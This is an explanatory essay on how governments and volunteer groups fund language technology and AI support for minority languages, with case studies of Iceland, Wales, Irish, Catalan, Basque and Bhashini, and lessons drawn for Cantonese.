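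Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak. Romansh has five regional written forms and a shared standard that a linguist designed in 1982. Jannis Vamvas and colleagues tested translation in all six forms in 2025 and found that existing systems translated from Romansh into German fairly well but had trouble translating into Romansh. A model that wrote only the shared standard would add to the pressure on speakers to give up the regional forms. Apertus's developers have documented its training data, so Romansh speakers can at least check which forms it learned from.

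India's government launched Bhashini in 2022. It offers translation and speech tools that developers can build into their services, and it began with the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. AI4Bharat, a university group that worked with Bhashini, released a collection of 230 million sentence pairs in 2023, including 644,000 that people had translated by hand. At the 2025 Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu festival, a chatbot used Bhashini to answer pilgrims in 11 languages.

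The 2011 census counted about 50 million Bhojpuri speakers, but the language is not on the constitutional list because officials class it as a form of Hindi. Bhashini started with the listed languages and has since gone beyond them, but its original scope shows how a language can miss out on public support because of its label. Cantonese speakers in Guangdong have the same problem.

### Iceland and the technology companies

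Iceland spent ISK 2,255 million (about US$17 million) on language technology between 2018 and 2022. According to *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the money paid for open collections of text and speech, a spelling and grammar checker, synthetic voices, a speech recogniser and a translation system.

In May 2022 a delegation led by Iceland's president met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI then chose Icelandic as the first language other than English in which to give GPT-4 special training. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, recruited 40 volunteers for this training. For each prompt, GPT-4 produced four answers, and a volunteer picked the best and corrected it. OpenAI used these choices and corrections to train the model further.

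An earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had gone badly. GPT-3 made up an Icelandic name for Donald Duck, while GPT-4 gave the real one, Andrés Önd. But after the first round of training, GPT-4 still made basic mistakes, such as using feminine adjectives with the masculine word for "wind" in an answer about babies napping outdoors. OpenAI's account is a customer story with a few chosen examples, so readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the volunteers and how much from a better model.

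The benefit also depends on what OpenAI does next. It has since replaced GPT-4, and outsiders can't tell how much of the volunteers' work it carried over. Microsoft's speech recogniser is a better example of what public spending can achieve, because the recordings remain open. If Microsoft stopped supporting Icelandic, another company could use them.

The ministry openly acknowledged that a planned fund to help businesses adopt the tools "never materialised". The ministry also said that the organisation running the programme had one employee working on it, and that nobody had clear responsibility for promoting the results. It found the tools' quality hard to judge because the country had not built good enough tests. Its next plan set aside ISK 60 million a year for adoption, along with at least 100 million for new development and 40 million for maintenance.

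Newer models do not always write better Icelandic. Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025), in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. They built a translator around the older one:

1. The model analyses the English text and picks out difficult words.
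2. The system looks those words up in an open English–Icelandic dictionary.
3. The model translates with the dictionary entries in front of it.
4. A separate program, which Miðeind had trained earlier, corrects the grammar.

In an international contest, this system came third, behind a human translator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 without these additions placed between eighth and tenth. The organisers didn't test Claude 3.5 on its own, so it's unclear how much the dictionary and grammar program helped. Miðeind then replaced Claude with Gemini and kept the rest of the system. A small country can therefore own the language-specific parts of a system and pay to use another company's model.

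Iceland has continued to work with foreign companies. Anthropic has run a pilot in which Icelandic teachers use Claude to plan lessons, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic and Iceland Unveil National AI Education Pilot*. But Arnþórsson (2026) argues in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* that public data are a national resource and that the state should build its own model. In October 2026 a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, including some on language technology (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

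Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, warned in November 2025 that Icelandic could fade within a generation as people read less of it and English gains ground. *Iceland's language under threat from AI* (Powell, 2025) reports that she blames both English-language media and AI. Her warning is a politician's forecast rather than a measurement, but she thinks Icelandic is in danger even though it has its own state, schools and publishers, and one of the best-funded technology programmes for its size.

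### Wales

Wales has spent much less. By June 2024 its government had invested £2.5 million in Welsh language technology since publishing a plan in 2018, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*. The Welsh Government's *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024) describes an agreement with OpenAI, announced that month, under which the partners would build open archives of Welsh data. This is better than transferring the data privately, because OpenAI's competitors can use the archives too. There seems to be no published comparison of ChatGPT's Welsh before and after the agreement.

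The results of smaller grants are easier to see. In 2025–26, Bangor University collected nearly half a million new pairs of English and Welsh sentences, according to the Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Another project added over 30,000 items to an open map with Welsh place names, and its website had more than a million unique visits. The Welsh parliament now uses that work for its constituency map. Government press officers use a publicly funded tool to transcribe ministers' Welsh interviews and check the output by hand, according to the Welsh Government's updates page, *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

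Microsoft Teams can now transcribe Welsh and English in the same meeting. This could matter more than a better chatbot, because bilingual colleagues often switch to English when one person doesn't speak Welsh or one piece of software doesn't support it. Nobody has published figures on whether people now use more Welsh in meetings.

### Testing companies' models in public

Ireland's agency for its Irish-speaking regions, Údarás na Gaeltachta, takes a cheaper approach. With university partners, it publishes a ranking of how well commercial and open models handle Irish. The agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fell from second place to sixth within a month, as new models joined the list. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so an Irish speaker who buys the most powerful model might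 get worse Irish.

Catalan speakers have something similar, run by a volunteer organisation, Softcatalà, rather than a government. Softcatalà tested 19 models in Catalan, ranked neither GPT nor Claude first (Noguera Martínez, *Ni GPT ni Claude*, 2026), and recommended a free model that people can run at home. Galicia's publicly funded Nós project presented its own evaluation tool at the European Parliament in autumn 2026 (CiTIUS, *O Proxecto Nós presenta no Parlamento Europeo unha ferramenta pioneira*, 2026).

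Rankings give companies a reason to improve their models only if the tests are sound. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines Icelandic tests and finds flaws in the machine-translated ones. A company could raise its model's score on such a test by tuning it to imitate bad Icelandic.

### Rights and international standards

The United Nations declared 2022 to 2032 the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, led by UNESCO. The decade's action plan includes digital tools, but governments and donors must supply most of the money. One result is a partnership with Meta, which in 2025 invited communities and governments to contribute at least ten hours of transcribed speech, plus written text and translations. The government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, joined to support Inuktitut. Meta gains training data from these contributions, so the questions about consent and control in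 the Māori case also apply.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require AI models to support any particular language or to write it well. Its explicit language rules mostly concern paperwork. For example, companies that sell high-risk systems must give regulators documents in a language the regulators can easily understand. The act also says that their training data must suit the place and setting where people will use the systems. A lawyer might argue that a medical system for Galicia therefore needs Galician data, but the act doesn't say so explicitly.

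National language laws have more effect, partly because they create text. Welsh public bodies have legal duties to provide services and documents in Welsh, and their translators produce the kind of paired English and Welsh sentences that developers need.

### What the money buys

These budgets cover different kinds of work, and the conversions and numbers of speakers are approximate.

| Programme | Public money | Per speaker |
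|---|---|---|
| Icelandic, 2018–22 | US$17 million | US$46 |
| Basque, to 2028 | US$12 million | US$15 |
| Welsh, 2018–24 | US$3 million | US$6 |
| Singapore's two model families | US$52 million | Well under US$1 |

Iceland's cost per speaker is high partly because building a useful corpus takes about the same work no matter how few people speak the language. But the cost per speaker also depends on how much a government chooses to spend. Welsh has fewer speakers than Basque but received less money per speaker.

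Open text and recordings are the safest thing for a government to buy, because they improve later models as well as current ones and the government doesn't have to guess which company will be ahead in two years. They can still go to waste if nobody maintains or promotes them, as happened in Iceland. Tests for language models are also cheap and reusable, but they need replacing once the questions end up in training data.

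Funding a national model is riskier. Building one trains local engineers and lets public bodies process private documents themselves, but a foreign model may overtake it within a year or two. The SEA-LION and Latxa teams responded by training new base models on their existing data, which keeps quality up but sacrifices some independence. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) presents SEA-LION's switch from Llama to Qwen as part of a commercial contest between American and Chinese suppliers.

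An agreement with a company can reach the most people for the least money, because they already use its products. It is also the easiest to lose. Icelandic was a good showcase for OpenAI in 2023, but a company needs only one or two showcases and may be less interested in later requests to support other small languages.

### Schools or software?

Critics of digital programmes can reasonably object that children learn a language from parents, carers and teachers. Training a new generation of Welsh-speaking teachers takes many years, while a minister who announces a partnership with OpenAI gets headlines at once. The 2021 census counted 538,000 Welsh speakers, about 24,000 fewer than in 2011, and the fall was concentrated among children. The census came too early to judge today's AI tools, but good software would not have fixed the main problem, which was the decline among children.

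Money is the weaker part of this objection. Wales's £2.5 million is about £420,000 a year, enough to pay roughly eight teachers at an assumed £50,000 each. Budgets can also grow, as in Catalonia, where the language-policy department planned to spend €126 million in 2026, more than double its 2023 budget, according to Diari Catalunya's *Record budget for Catalan*. Digital work was one of several aims.

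Fluent speakers' time is harder to replace. Iceland could easily spare 40 volunteers to correct GPT-4, but a community with 40 fluent elders would do better to have them talk to children.

Supporters of digital work reply that, however well schools teach a language, people will use it less in everyday tools that don't support it. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who led Iceland's language-technology centre, told OpenAI that gathering data and building local software was not enough, because Icelandic had to be in the applications people use every day. A teenager who learns Welsh at school but can't dictate a message in it has one more reason to use English. The argument is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect.

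Some projects serve both aims. Welsh pupils and teachers can download synthetic Welsh voices from the national schools platform and use them with software for blind people, which lets a blind child do schoolwork in Welsh. Extra evening classes could not do that. But for a language that children are no longer learning, schools and families should come first, and software is worth buying mainly where it helps them.

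### Which lessons fit Cantonese?

Much of the European model depends on institutions that write in the minority language. Basque has about 800,000 adult speakers, but the first Latxa corpus was three times the size of YueData's raw text, an unknown part of which isn't Cantonese. Basque schools, newspapers and public bodies produce formal Basque every day. Hong Kong's government also publishes a great deal, but in English and standard written Chinese. Collecting its documents as Bangor University collected Welsh ones would worsen the imbalance between those languages and Cantonese.

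The best substitute would be transcripts of the Cantonese spoken in Hong Kong's legislature, courts and public broadcasts. Hong Kong's government could pay for them as a service to deaf people and researchers without taking a position on whether schools should teach written Cantonese. Iceland's whole five-year budget would come to 20 US cents per Cantonese speaker, and is about a tenth of what Hong Kong had already approved in computing subsidies by mid-2026.

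Miðeind's approach also suits Cantonese. A Hong Kong developer could combine whichever model is best with a Cantonese dictionary and a checker that corrects stray Mandarin. This would need far less text than training a model, and the developer could keep the dictionary and checker when changing models. The checker would need a setting for standard written Chinese.

Cantonese speakers have no president of their own to lead a delegation to San Francisco, and the UN's Decade of Indigenous Languages doesn't cover Cantonese because it isn't Indigenous in the UN's sense. But Cantonese has 85 million speakers, a much bigger market than Icelandic, so companies have a commercial reason to listen to them. Softcatalà's example may be the easiest to copy. A university or volunteer group could test new models every month and publish separate scores for understanding Cantonese, writing it and staying in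 Cantonese throughout long answers. The group would need a modest budget and Cantonese speakers to judge the writing, and it could publish the results in Toronto or London without any government's permission.
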